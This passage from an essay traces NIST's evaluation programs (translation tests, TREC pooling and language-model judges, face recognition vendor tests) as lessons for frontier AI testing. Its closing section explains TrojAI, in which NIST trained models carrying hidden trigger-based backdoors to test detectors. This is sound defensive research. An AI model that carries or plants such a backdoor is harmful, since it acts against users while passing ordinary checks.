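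NIST separately played recorded speech to the systems and had bilingual judges check whether each important word came through. Sanders, Bronsart and colleagues (2008), in *Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-level Concepts*, report that the typical system translating into Arabic went from 1.55 correct words per error in January 2007 to 4.32 in July. The judges also rated whether each translation was adequate as a whole, because counting words could miss a disastrous mistake, such as translating "there are now landmines" as "there are no landmines". The two measures had correlations of 0.96 or more across the five systems, and the staff found no clear case of a translation that scored well on words but had the wrong meaning.

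TRANSTAC also shows how far these tests were from elicitation. Weiss and colleagues intended the lab sessions, held in a quiet room with both speakers seated, to show the systems at their best. But the systems generally did better outdoors. The speakers seemed more engaged there and may have spoken more clearly over the noise, and the Iraqi speakers could hear the Marines' English because headphones were impractical outside. NIST had guessed wrong about which conditions would produce the best performance. A similar mistake could lead a frontier tester to underestimate a model.

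The first system NIST tested also did better when the staff repeated its lab scenes several days later. The speakers now knew the scenes and had probably learned to phrase things in ways the systems could handle. NIST considered this unfair to whichever system went first and planned to test all of them in parallel next time. That was right for a contest meant to compare how well systems worked for ordinary users. A frontier tester who saw scores rise with the user's skill would want to keep practicing until the scores leveled off.

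### When a model does the grading

A language model that grades another model's answers is a less expensive substitute for human judges, as BLEU was. NIST could check the model's grades the way it checked BLEU, by having people grade a sample of the answers, comparing the two sets of grades, and repeating the comparison when a new kind of system appears. Some of the staff who had done this work were still at NIST when generative AI arrived. Mark Przybocki, the division's chief in 2026, was the first author of the 2008 MetricsMATR results. In 2021 NIST was also designing metrics for systems that describe short videos in words, another task with many acceptable answers. The staff later faced the question of whether language models' judgments of search results match people's, and they evaluated summaries again in a 2024 pilot.

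The old metrics were most reliable for ranking systems by average quality. A frontier tester may have to decide whether one answer would help someone make a weapon. That is more like grading a single sentence, where the correlation never got above 0.74 even with four references. The tester also can't rely on similarity to a reference, since a model might find a method that no expert has written down.

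Validating a grader also requires human judges who agree with one another, and this was hard to achieve even for translation. Sanders and colleagues trained the TRANSTAC judges on examples, but agreement between pairs of them on a four-point scale had a median kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The problem has outlasted the old metrics. In *20 Years of WMT*, a November 2025 talk on the annual Conference on Machine Translation, Koehn (2025) reported that essentially all entries now use language models, but that disagreement between judges is still a problem for human evaluation. A better automatic grader doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide which human grades it should match.

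NIST dealt with disagreement among judges in TRANSTAC by averaging the scores of five or six bilingual judges. It would be much harder to find that many chemists with security clearances to grade the same answers about nerve agents.

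## The Text REtrieval Conference and its pooled judgments

NIST's search specialists had already studied how disagreement among judges affects a test. They run TREC, which began in 1992 as an offshoot of TIPSTER, a DARPA research program. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind the speech contests, asked Donna Harman of NIST to help create a large set of test documents. Harman suggested releasing the set to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results.

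Researchers at the time had no good way to compare search systems. A search test needs documents, topics (descriptions of what a searcher wants to know) and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC collection had about 750,000. People had judged every document for every topic in the earliest collections, but doing that for 750,000 documents and 50 topics would take 37.5 million judgments. At two a minute, one person would need more than 150 years of full-time work.

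### How pooling works

NIST solved the problem with pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Each system ranks the documents by likely relevance to a topic. NIST takes the top of each list, traditionally the first 100 documents, and merges them into one pool without duplicates. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, judges every document in the pool without knowing which system found it. NIST counts every document outside the pool as not relevant, so the method relies on the systems together finding most of the relevant documents.

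Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents assessors must judge. For TREC-8, the 1999 round, they judged 86,830 documents across 50 topics (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*). That was about 0.3% of the 26 million possible pairs of topic and document.

Suppose three systems search for one topic and NIST pools the top three documents from each. The first system returns A, B and C, the second returns B, D and A, and the third returns E, B and F. The pool contains six documents, A to F. The assessor decides that A, D and E are relevant.

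NIST can now score each system's full list. A common measure is average precision:

average precision = (sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document) / (number of known relevant documents)

Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. Average precision is the sum of the precision at each relevant document's rank, divided by the number of relevant documents. A relevant document that the system never returns adds nothing to the sum. If the system that began with A, B and C then returns D and G, its precision is 1/1 at A, in rank 1, and 2/4 at D, in rank 4. It never returns E, the third relevant document, so its average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.50. A system's mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all topics.

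Suppose another team builds a system after the contest, and it returns H, A, D and E. Nobody has judged H, so H counts as not relevant. The new system scores (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. If H is actually relevant, the list was perfect and should have scored 1.

### When assessors disagree

A TREC score therefore depends on both who judged the documents and which systems filled the pool. In 1998, Voorhees examined the effect of the judges in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For the topics of the fourth TREC, two more assessors judged documents independently of the original one. The three often disagreed. Of the documents that at least one of any two assessors called relevant, both chose only 42% to 49%.

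Voorhees then ranked the systems using different sets of judgments and compared the rankings with a measure called Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings −1. NIST gives the mean tau as 0.938, so changing assessors reversed the order of only about 3% of the pairs of systems. The result held for other topics and measures, and when a group made the judgments instead of one person. One likely reason is that a strict assessor is strict with every system, and assessors' quirks on single topics partly cancel out over 50 topics.

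The judges still have to know the subject. In a 2008 experiment that NIST's Ian Soboroff helped run, two groups of subject experts produced similar rankings of systems, but judges without that expertise produced different ones. A frontier tester who doesn't have enough chemists should therefore be wary of using students instead, even with good instructions.

Researchers have since repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 TREC collection, with two new annotators for each topic. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that agreement on relevance was again low and the system rankings were again stable. But when the researchers scored the annotators as if they were search systems, they could not meaningfully separate the best systems from the annotators. A score higher than the annotators' may only show that a system's results match the original assessor's personal preferences.

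### Systems outside the pool

Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, devised a test in 1998 for bias against systems that did not contribute to the pool. As *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) explains, the tester takes a system that did contribute, deletes the relevant documents that it alone found, and scores it again as if it had not contributed. Zobel found that scores changed by an average of 0.5% for the fifth TREC's main collection and 2.2% for the third's.

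NIST made the test stricter by deleting every document that only one team's entries had found, since a team's entries often resemble one another. Scores for TREC-8 still changed by only 0.8% on average. The average changes were 6.3% and 8.0% for two collections that tested searches across languages, so newcomers' scores on those collections needed more caution.

This test can't detect relevant documents that every system misses, and systems that all work the same way will miss the same ones. In 2005 Chris Buckley of the company Sabir Research entered an unusual system that used long queries built from documents assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. On a new collection of about a million news stories, the system scored only slightly better than the median, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant ones that no other system had contributed.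 Without them its score would have fallen by 23%, from 0.266 to 0.202.

Buckley and three NIST colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. So many stories contained the words in a topic's title that they crowded relevant stories with different wording out of the pool.

The 2022 study tested whether the TREC-8 collection, by then more than 20 years old, could fairly score neural search systems, which learn from examples how queries relate to documents. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents, found by five new systems (three of them neural) and by 52 old entries that had not contributed to the original pools. Only 158 of these documents were relevant. The rankings of all 134 entries before and after the additions had a tau of 0.993. Voorhees and colleagues concluded that the large judging budget in 1999 was well spent. But the best neural system ranked only 52nd under the original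 judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how fairly the collection would score a system far better than any from 1999.

The extra judgments barely changed the rankings but lowered the scores. The top entry's mean average precision fell from 0.469 to 0.459. This matters little to search researchers, who mostly want to know which system is better and don't have to decide whether 0.46 is too high. A frontier tester may have to decide whether a model that completes 30% of a set of attacks is dangerous. Even an accurate ranking isn't enough to decide that, because all of the ranked models might be dangerous, or none of them.

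TREC gave its staff little practice in drawing such a line. They came closest in a series of health misinformation contests that began in 2019. According to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, the contests penalized wrong or deceptive documents more heavily than irrelevant ones. The scoring took harm into account, but it still compared systems with one another.

### The economic return

TREC's collections were useful well beyond the contests. By about 2020, NIST had built roughly 200 of them for tasks that included legal searches, spam filtering and finding medical papers. In 2008, NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the program's value.

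Rowe and colleagues compared the years from 1991 to 2009 with an imagined history in which TREC never existed and no public agency did the same job. They used contingent valuation, which meant asking researchers how much value they had received from TREC's data, methods and workshops. They got 404 responses and based the US estimates on the 93 from the United States. Of those 93 respondents, 28 worked at companies that accounted for 58% of US corporate spending on search research in 2008.

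RTI estimated benefits of $105 million for the organizations the survey covered, or $153 million when it extrapolated to others. NIST and its partners had spent $29 million, and users had spent about $1 million to take part or adopt the materials. Using a 7% annual discount rate, RTI estimated a return of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar spent.

The range makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Nearly everyone in the US sample had used TREC's materials, and they had to price something they had not bought, in some cases many years later. NIST also paid for the study. But the ratio leaves out the benefits to ordinary search engine users. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, though that figure is also guesswork.

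The cost is more certain, averaging only about $1.5 million a year. NIST could run TREC so cheaply partly because the teams built and ran their own systems. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told RTI that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s on. By then the search companies were working with much larger document sets than NIST's. Frontier testing could face the same problem, because the companies that build the models have far more computing power and data than a small public laboratory.

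### A pandemic test in a month

In 2020 the TREC staff had to work much faster than usual. At the White House's request, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released a collection of coronavirus papers on 16 March. NIST joined the institute, the National Library of Medicine and two universities to build TREC-COVID, a search test based on the collection. They released the first 30 topics on 15 April, and 56 teams had submitted results by 23 April.

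*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams usually have two to six months to submit results, and judging takes another one to three months. TREC-COVID had collected five rounds of submissions by 3 August. The organizers added five topics with each new round to keep up with questions such as whether dexamethasone worked as a treatment. 92 teams took part, and assessors made 69,318 judgments.

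In the first round, the organizers could pool only the top seven documents from one entry per team, and assessors judged about 290 documents per topic, compared with more than 1,700 at TREC-8. *TREC-COVID* (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020) warned that comparisons between systems were probably unstable on many measures. For eight of the 30 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, which strongly suggests that many other relevant documents had not been found. The organizers therefore emphasized measures that depend less on unjudged documents, and gradually added missing judgments in later rounds.

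The organizers also had to prevent a form of contamination. Teams could train their systems on the judgments from earlier rounds, so a system could have scored well just by returning documents already judged relevant. Before scoring each new round, the organizers removed every document that assessors had already judged for that topic.

This is the best evidence so far for the eighth capacity, working in weeks, but it concerns a new version of a familiar test. The staff had been pooling search results for almost three decades and already had teams that knew the process. They would have had to learn new skills to build a first simulated network for cyberattacks.

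TREC-COVID also shows how NIST could borrow expertise. Judging medical papers required training in biology or medicine, so the organizers recruited 17 indexers from the National Library of Medicine, 10 medical students who had lost their hospital placements to the pandemic, and 40 people with medical or biomedical degrees, whom the Allen Institute paid. This supports the more generous reading of the counterfactual, in which other agencies lend their experts. But the papers were public, and the judges needed no security clearance.

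### Language models as judges

Judging is expensive. A typical TREC contest needs about six contractors for two to four weeks, plus people to train and monitor them, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). By 2023 researchers were asking whether a language model could do the work. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes a trial in which GPT-3.5 and another chatbot judged 1,000 topic-document pairs from each of two TREC collections, to be compared with the human assessors' judgments.

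TREC took up generative AI in 2024 with a contest on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Assessors now had to grade the answers as well as judge whether documents were relevant. The organizers returned to an idea much like the pyramid method for summaries, and tried using a language model both to list the facts a good answer should contain and to look for them in the answers.

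In an article that gives a personal view and not necessarily NIST's, Soboroff objected to letting a model write the answer key. A search system's job is to decide which documents are relevant, so anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance could use that model as the search system. The key also caps the score, since no ranking can beat one that puts all the documents in the key first. In the example above, the system that found H lost points for it. If a language model writes the key, a better model will find relevant documents that the key leaves out, and will appear to be worse.

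Soboroff had seen a version of this in a 2001 experiment that replaced the assessors' choices with random picks from the pool. The picks favored documents that many systems had found, so the scores mostly measured how typical each system was. The best systems looked as bad as the worst because both returned documents that the others didn't.

Paul Thomas and colleagues were more optimistic. They reported in 2024 that a language model's labels for a major commercial search engine were more accurate than those of any outside labeler and cost far less. Soboroff replied that the labels were about as useful as those of crowd workers but no better than those of a trained team. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) links many of the models' false positives to passages that contain words from the query. The 2005 pools were also biased toward documents containing query words.

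Soboroff and Hoa Trang Dang, who had run NIST's summarization tests, then helped test model judges in the 2024 contest. They and their coauthors found that the systems ranked in much the same order whether a model or NIST's assessors judged the retrieved documents, although the assessors were stricter. The model therefore did well on the standard that Voorhees had used to defend human judges in 1998.

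That result doesn't refute Soboroff's argument, because the ceiling matters most for systems better than the judge, and a high overall correlation can hide mistakes about a few top entries. Soboroff acknowledges that human answer keys have a ceiling too. It matters more whether the judge's mistakes favor particular systems. One person's mistakes are unlikely to match those of any search system, but a language model may make the same mistakes as a system built on it, and would then give that system credit for them.

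Soboroff would accept a model as judge if it had information that the tested systems lacked, for example from further training on human judgments of the same topics. A frontier tester can do something similar by giving the grading model an expert's solution that the tested model has never had access to. Soboroff would also let a model check the assessors' work for mistakes.

The ceiling affects only some frontier tests. In the network break-in, the hidden string is correct whatever the tester thinks of the method, so a model can be better at hacking than the people who built the test and still get full credit. Advice on making a weapon has no such string to check, and a model grading the advice of a more capable one might mark down a step that would work because it isn't capable enough to assess that step.

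## The Face Recognition Vendor Test

Face recognition tests avoid most of TREC's trouble with judges, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. NIST has helped run such tests since 2000, for most of that time under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), and people who want the government to test AI often cite them as an example to follow. Companies give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies never see, whereas teams in the speech and search contests ran their own systems and sent in the output.

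### From an Army program to continuous testing

The method for the Face Recognition Vendor Test came from outside NIST. In the 1990s DARPA sponsored a face recognition research program called FERET, and researchers at the Army Research Laboratory tested the resulting software, as Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996) describe in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*. When FERET ended in 1997, face recognition existed mostly as prototypes in universities and research labs, but by 2000 companies were selling it. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*, NIST modeled the first test of these products on FERET, and two Navy centers carried it out. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Evaluation Report*, list the test's sponsors as DARPA, the National Institute of Justice and a Pentagon counterdrug office.

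Jonathon Phillips had worked on FERET for the Army, was at DARPA when the 2000 results came out and later managed a face recognition project at NIST. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues), the report on the next round, also lists as a co-author Elham Tabassi, who later led NIST's AI program. So NIST's best-known AI test grew out of a method that other agencies had paid for and developed. That counts slightly against the strictest reading of the counterfactual, in which NIST gets no such help, although NIST's own staff did most of the work over the next two decades.

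NIST ran the early vendor tests only occasionally. In 2017, as Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test* announced, it switched to continuous testing, which let companies submit new software whenever it was ready. In 2023 it split the program in two. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* explains that the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over the tests of who is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other questions, such as how old the person looks and whether someone has tampered with the image.

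### How a submission works

A company adapts its software to an interface that NIST has published, a fixed set of commands in the programming language C++. The company then compiles the program into machine code and sends it to NIST, which can run it but can't easily see how it works. This protects the company's trade secrets. Developers anywhere in the world can enter for free. In most tracks a developer may submit once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

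NIST's computers then feed photographs to the program. The program finds the face in each one and turns it into a template, a list of numbers in the company's own secret format. When NIST asks it to compare two templates, it returns a similarity score. Each company uses its own scale. Patrick Grother, who has worked on the tests since 2002, showed this in a talk using two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), the slides for the talk, lists scores of 6,803.72 from one recent program and 0.4118 from another, both strong matches. Two programs from 2014 failed to match the same pictures.

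NIST tests face recognition software for two uses. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a traveler's face with the photograph in a passport. Identification, or one-to-many search, looks for a face in a gallery that may include millions of people.

The photographs come from government operations and include police mugshots, visa application photos and pictures taken at border crossings. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) gives a practical reason for keeping them from developers: companies often sell face recognition to customers whose images they will never see. Testing on unseen photographs therefore resembles how the software is used. It also stops companies from training on the test photographs.

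Finally, NIST publishes the error rates under each company's name, and does so quickly. The February 2021 edition of the search report added eight new programs, and NIST planned the next edition for the first week of March. This is better evidence for the eighth capacity, working in weeks, than the hurried pandemic search test, because NIST kept up this pace routinely. But NIST had already built the test, and each new program used the same interface.

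NIST does not certify the software. Many entries are prototypes, so a police department may be using something different from what the company submitted.

### False matches and false non-matches

Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) quotes Grother's view that no single percentage can express a program's accuracy. NIST reports two error rates, which correspond to the false alarms and misses of the speaker tests:

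false match rate = comparisons of different people that score at or above the threshold / all comparisons of different people

false non-match rate = comparisons of the same person that score below the threshold / all comparisons of the same person

As in the speaker tests, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but here the buyer chooses the threshold. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software that shows how much this choice matters. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to pictures of people who had committed crimes. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, although its instructions recommended 99% for police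 work.

Searching a large gallery of faces requires a far lower false match rate than unlocking a phone. A program with a false match rate of one in a million that compares a stranger's face with 12 million others will return about 12 wrong people. Grother and colleagues described a case from their 2021 data in which 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million required almost 4 trillion comparisons. A program that compares faces in pairs would need a false match rate of about one in 5 billion to give a false positive in only one search in 400.

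### What zero errors can prove

Such rates are hard to establish. If a program makes no errors at all in a test, its true error rate could still be above zero, and a simple rule gives the limit. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

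(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the error rate the rule of three. Apple says a random stranger has less than about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID. To support that figure with an error-free test, Apple would need 3 million independent comparisons.

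A small set of photographs can supply that many comparisons, because pictures of just 2,500 people make about 3.1 million pairs. The pairs are not independent, since one person with a very ordinary face appears in 2,499 of them, so NIST uses many more. According to FAS, NIST calculates false match rates for its demographic comparisons from over a billion pairs. At a rate of one in a million, that would produce about a thousand false matches, enough to measure the rate well rather than only set an upper limit on it.

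A test of dangerous abilities might have 30 tasks. If the model fails every one, the upper bound on its success rate is 3/30, or 10%, and an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Testers can't create more tasks by pairing the ones they have, and each new task may take an expert days to write. The 10% figure also assumes that the 30 tasks are a random sample of what attackers would try, and they never are.

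NIST's face testers would have understood this problem better than most people writing AI benchmarks in 2023, but they would not have had their usual solution.

### The 2018 results

In 2018 NIST ran what it called the largest public, independent test of face recognition up to then. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports results for 127 programs on more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. With good portraits, the best programs failed less than 0.2% of the time to find a person in a gallery of 12 million. NIST (2018) compared this with failure rates of 4% in its 2014 report and 5% in 2010.

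The galleries in those years were smaller, but NIST had kept the old photographs secret and could repeat the earlier test exactly. This table compares the best programs companies submitted in October 2013, for the 2014 report, with the best from June 2018. Both groups searched the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

| What counts as a miss | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person is not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% |
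| The right person is not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person scores below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The first two rows support the headline claim of a roughly twentyfold improvement, but the third shows only a sixfold improvement. The third row uses a threshold at which one in a thousand searches for people who aren't in the gallery gives a false positive, and it matters most where nobody has time to check every result. In the larger gallery of 12 million, Microsoft's best program failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, but it missed the right person in 15.8% of searches at the strict threshold. Both figures are correct, so a careless buyer could easily rely on the wrong one.

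Errors in NIST's test data also caused some of the apparent misses. When the staff corrected for mistakes in the government's records, Microsoft's miss rate fell from 0.45% to 0.27%. In 2020 they removed more bad images, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person, and all the programs did better. Even NIST's cleanest ground truth needed correcting once the software became more accurate than the records. A frontier model tester with a faulty answer key has the same problem, and usually has fewer questions in which to spot the errors.

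The improvement came from the industry's switch to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning system that works well on images. NIST didn't cause the switch, but it showed buyers that software from before it was out of date and that error rates varied widely, in some conditions from a few tenths of a percent to above 50%.

### The 2019 report on demographic differences

By 2019 the public was debating whether face recognition worked worse for some groups. Much of the debate relied on two studies that had found poor results for Black women, but both had tested programs that guess a person's sex, which is a different task from recognizing someone. NIST had the data to examine recognition directly. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

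False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality immigration photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Several programs from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause. Women, children and elderly people also had more false matches. Some of the most accurate search programs showed no detectable difference in false positives.

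Earlier academic work had often hidden this effect because researchers adjusted the threshold for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared the false non-match rates. Real systems almost always use one threshold for everyone, so false match rates can differ between groups. NIST held the threshold fixed and reported both error rates, a choice that required knowing how airports and police forces set up their equipment.

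The study is probably the best example of the old division turning a public worry into a measurement. The staff had not designed the program to look for this harm, but they could add the analysis fairly easily because the government's records already listed age, sex and either race or country of birth. No agency already has comparable data for measuring whether a model might help someone culture a virus.

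NIST advised users to find out how their own software behaved, but it did not say how large a difference was acceptable. It did not have the authority to impose a limit, and the right limit depends on how the software is used.

### The program in 2026

NIST closed the face tests for several weeks in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers and add data, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. By March 2026, the one-to-one test included more than 350 programs. A newcomer ranked 112th on border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

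The best program at the end of that month missed about one mugshot match in 500 at the same setting. According to FAS, the program's error rate was about 18 times as high when it compared visa photographs with pictures from an airport kiosk. Grother's June slides list the remaining causes of error, mainly very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries. Identical twins also remain a problem. He warned that a tiny, blurred image can produce a high score against the wrong person, so bad photographs cause false matches as well as misses.

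With the leaders so close together, rankings depend more on the details of the test. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes companies competing on side views and very large galleries. For programs that estimate age, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking changes with image resolution and the legal age limit in question. In October, NIST set a new minimum accuracy that developers must reach in one-to-one matching before they can enter the search test, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). This requirement probably saves computing time, since searches through millions of faces take a lot of computation.

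The demographic gaps have not closed. FAS examined the program that ranked first in March 2025 and found 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabeled photographs may be more common for some countries than others. But even for broad groups, the top ten programs had on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that in practice the difference between racial groups was closer to a factor of 1.5.

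FATE includes some tests against deliberate deception, the nearest thing in the program to red teaming. In a morphing attack, someone blends two people's faces into one passport photograph so that both can travel on it. According to Grother's slides, software that looks for morphs in a single image can work well on morphs made with the blending tools it was trained on, but doesn't generalize to new tools. Anyone who trains a model to refuse known tricks for extracting dangerous advice should expect a similar weakness against new tricks. But NIST was testing whether the software could catch an attack, not trying to elicit a hidden ability from it.

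### What the results changed

Government buyers have used the program directly. FedScoop reported that Customs and Border Protection relies on NIST to evaluate the software the agency uses. NIST also used real entry and exit photographs to simulate passengers boarding a plane by face recognition. This simulation comes closer to testing a whole operation than a leaderboard does.

Companies compete on the results, and since 2019 they have competed on fairness too. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* describes how Idemia advertised nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's figures. NIST now publishes the differences between groups for each program in a running table, *FRTE Demographics*. The effect has been uneven. FAS found that some companies that submitted several versions between 2018 and 2026 had reduced the differences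 a lot, while others had made no progress or become worse.

Good measurements also did not prevent misuse. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. In one case, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a man in a hood. NIST's demographic tests don't include such pictures or cover an officer's decision to trust the result. After the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to accuse customers of shoplifting, federal regulators banned it from doing so for five years, whereas NIST could only have published measurements.

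### How far the analogy goes

One argument against using this program as a guide to frontier testing is that face tests have a ground truth that nobody can reasonably dispute. There is none for how persuasive a model is, or for how much its explanation of a chemical process would help a terrorist. NIST's success with faces may therefore be weak evidence that it could measure vaguer things.

This objection holds for the face tests taken alone. But the same division had spent years evaluating translations and summaries, which can have more than one good answer, and some frontier tests have firm answers, such as the hidden string a model must find in a hacking exercise. The objection is strongest for tests of biology and chemistry and weak for tests of cyberattacks.

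A second objection is that the government's unusual advantage in photographs does not extend to text. The government takes millions of photographs with names attached, and nobody else can legally assemble the same collection. But AI companies have gathered text on a scale that NIST could never match.

For weapons, though, the government does hold knowledge that companies lack. Other agencies hold it, and NIST would depend on them to share it, as it did for photographs, with mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security has supported the face tests for years. But Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reported that NIST wanted to test software on selfies and scans of driver's licenses but didn't have suitable data. It had also put a test of spoofing detection on hold until it could get more data. NIST's experience with faces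 suggests that it can make good use of what another agency gives it, but that its tests stall when no one can supply the data.

The third complaint is that NIST did not keep pace elsewhere. University and company researchers built the benchmarks that most of the field used for recognizing objects and understanding language, such as COCO and SuperGLUE. Even NIST's collection of handwritten digits became popular only after Yann LeCun and others remade it as MNIST. They mixed NIST's training digits, which came from Census Bureau employees, with its test digits, which came from high school students.

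NIST's arrangement is partly defensible, because a system that learns from clerks' handwriting and can then read students' handwriting has shown that it can generalize. NIST's face tests also require systems to generalize. Its sponsors wanted tests of speech, search and faces, so it would be unfair to blame the staff for not building benchmarks that nobody had asked for. The staff's lack of experience still matters to the counterfactual, because by 2023 they had not built any of the standard tests of general language models, and the people who had built them worked elsewhere.

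The face program was valuable for its technical design as well as for preventing companies from cheating. In 2018, Grother and colleagues compared NIST's test with two well-known academic ones. Labeled Faces in the Wild tested one-to-one matching at very high false match rates, which they considered an easy task. MegaFace mainly measured how often the right person ranked first. Neither measured whether a program could search a huge gallery while rarely matching someone to a stranger, which is what visa offices need. NIST's test was better because its designers knew how their sponsors would use the software. Protection against cheating is also valuable by itself when developers train language models on most of the public internet. NIST's 2026 blind-data tests apply the same idea to models that interpret images and text.

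Getting access to frontier models is a harder problem. A face recognition company loses little by sending NIST a compiled program, because the program runs on NIST's own computers, its workings stay hidden, and a high ranking helps sell it. Frontier developers rarely hand over their models, because the files are among their most valuable assets and need a lot of specialized hardware to run. Testers therefore normally send questions to the developer's machines, under access agreements like those NIST later negotiated.

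Models that anyone can download are an exception, because NIST can run them on its own machines with its own secret data, much as it runs face recognition software. But NIST would still have to do the elicitation, which face recognition companies do themselves before they enter the test.

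## Tests for hidden backdoors and manipulated media

NIST's speech, search and face tests often used difficult material, but most of it was not meant to deceive. Before 2023, NIST also ran two programs that used deliberately tampered test material. In the media forensics evaluations, software had to find altered images and video. In TrojAI, run for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), it had to find AI models with hidden backdoors. TrojAI came closer to frontier testing than anything else NIST did in those years, because the test items were AI models.

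### How TrojAI worked

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that someone has built into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. NIST gives the example of a traffic sign classifier whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled as a speed limit sign. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem, because ordinary stop signs have no yellow squares.

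IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the concern was that many organizations get models from outside suppliers or public repositories and can't inspect the training data, so they need a way to check the finished model. IARPA paid four teams of companies and universities to develop detectors, and NIST ran the tests.

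For each detection round, NIST and its partners trained models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models with the answers so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the test models on a NIST server, where a team could try a detector roughly every 12 hours. Most rounds also had a holdout set, which showed whether teams had merely adapted their detectors to the test models through repeated attempts. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams met the target on the holdout set too. The program's rounds used 19,264 models in total.

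As in the face tests, teams sent NIST their software and never received the test items. NIST kept the models from them because IARPA wanted automatic detection, and people who had the models could have examined each one by hand. NIST ran the teams' code in virtual machines with no internet connection to keep government computers safe. A frontier tester needs similar isolation when an AI agent attacks a simulated network.

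### Clean models that looked sabotaged

The testers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which models had them, but even clean models can misbehave. A badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two signs looks much like one with a backdoor. Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to exploit a weakness nobody planted, can also make a clean model seem to have a backdoor.

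False positives were a problem throughout the program. In October 2020 the staff moved straight to the third round, partly because of concerns about false positives in the second. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) describes the new models as identical to the old ones except for adversarial training, which uses altered inputs to make a model harder to fool.

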